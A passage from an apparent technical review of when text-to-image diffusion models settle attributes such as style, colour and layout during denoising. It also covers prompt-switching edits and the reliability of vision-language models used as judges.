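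Other experiments that apply a prompt during only part of denoising also suggest that some attributes are settled in the middle steps. *Disentangled Stylized Image Generation via IP-Cross-Attention Rearrangement* (2026) supplied a picture as a style example during different periods and found that style entered mainly at intermediate steps. In *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), the prompt named a different kind of object in each of three periods, and the result could have the layout of a picture of balls, the shapes of mugs and the surface of metal.

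"Style" also covers different things, and the scene affects when style is settled. Switching to a new style had stopped working by about τ = 0.5 for a bowl of fruit, but it worked until later for a kitchen interior.

### Does colour settle early or late?

The evidence on colour is mixed. Sammani and colleagues place it among the early attributes, and *ProSpect* (2023) likewise reports that the first steps mostly determine layout and colour. But the oracle of Yamamoto and colleagues still improved considerably on colour between steps 6 and 13. The Sammani and Yamamoto studies both included a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain the difference.

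Sammani and colleagues put the colour in the prompt and always asked about a table, whereas the oracle's questions concerned details that the prompt left open, on any object, however small. Size probably matters because averaging over a large area cancels out some of the noise. Averaging over 400 positions in the latent reduces independent noise by a factor of 20, while averaging over 4 positions only halves it. A table's colour can therefore stand out from the noise long before the colour of somebody's eyes. This fits Prasad and colleagues' maps, where sharks and fruit separated by overall colour long before people separated by hair colour.

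The two studies also differ in that one tests whether switching the prompt can still change an attribute, while the other tests whether an oracle can read it. A prompt switch can fail at step 10 because the table's colour is already fixed, even though the oracle can't yet read it reliably and the preview is still blurred. Yamamoto and colleagues describe their results as consistent with Sammani and colleagues', and they may well be, but the oracle's improvement between steps 6 and 13 isn't evidence that colour can still change during those steps.

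*Enhancing Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformer via Split-Text Conditioning* (2025) gives a third order, with objects first, then relations between them, then attributes. Its method withholds attribute phrases from the denoiser until a later step. Since "attribute" can mean a fine texture as well as a colour, this order can hold on average but fail in particular cases, such as the colour of a large red table.

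A prompt switch may also fail because the denoiser has largely stopped using the prompt. In *eDiff-I* (2022), switching the prompt during the first 40% of denoising changed the picture completely, while switching it in the last 7% changed nothing. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) removed the prompt partway through and concludes that it mainly decides the overall shape, after which the model fills in the details without it. Yamamoto and colleagues found that attention heads contributed less through the text positions at later steps. A late switch from a red table to a blue one may therefore fail even if changing the activations directly would still change the colour. Trying both on the same generations would show whether the colour was already fixed or the denoiser had stopped using the prompt.

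### A vision-language model as the judge

The insertion-success curves depend on yes-or-no answers from one model, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters. Sammani and colleagues compared it with three other vision-language models on pictures of animals, and all four produced similar curves. For "elegant", "art" and "creative", the smallest model gave clearly lower scores than the rest, though its curves had a similar shape.

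These comparisons included no human labels, so they can't rule out mistakes that the models share. Zhang and colleagues compared models with people on 2,400 pictures, but mainly asked which object was on which side or was doing what. Agreement with people beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.47 to 0.81 across four model judges. One measure of how strongly pictures favour one side was 54.9 with the weakest judge's labels and 90.3 with people's labels.

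Errors of this kind would distort some attributes more than others. A person either wears glasses or doesn't, but "old" has no sharp boundary. If a late switch adds a few wrinkles, a strict judge answers no and a lenient one yes, so the crossing point moves even though the pictures are the same. The order of weather, age and accessories might therefore partly reflect how strictly the judge assesses each. People could check this with fairly little effort by labeling a few hundred pictures near the 50% point for every category.

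### Choosing when to edit

An early switch leaves more time to produce the attribute but also changes more of the rest of the picture. Sammani and colleagues measured this on 1,760 edited pictures. The first column of numbers below is the CLIP similarity between the edited and original pictures. The second is the similarity between the directions in which the picture and the prompt changed.

| Edit | Similarity to the original | Match with the requested change |
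|---|---|---|
| Switch at the 30% point | 0.934 | 0.101 |
| Switch at the 50% point | 0.889 | 0.139 |
| Switch at the 70% point | 0.835 | 0.168 |
| Switch at the 90% point | 0.768 | 0.196 |
| NTI+P2P | 0.867 | 0.098 |
| Stable Flow | 0.832 | 0.063 |

Switching at the 50% point beat two existing editing methods, NTI+P2P and Stable Flow, on both measures. Sammani and colleagues recommend switching between the 50% and 70% points, which for accessories in SDXL means between about steps 19 and 24 of 40. Edits still fail fairly often in that range, and when one does, a user who needs that particular picture has to try again a few steps earlier.

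The best time to start an edit also depends on what should stay the same. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that when changing the text in an image, starting later preserved the rest of the image better and even improved the new text, up to an optimal step.

Sometimes it helps to withhold a detail until the layout has formed. Zhang and colleagues began with a neutral prompt such as "two people in a park" and switched to "a man and a woman in a park" at step 2. The delay reduced the share of FLUX-dev's pictures with the more common left-right arrangement from about 95% to about 61%.
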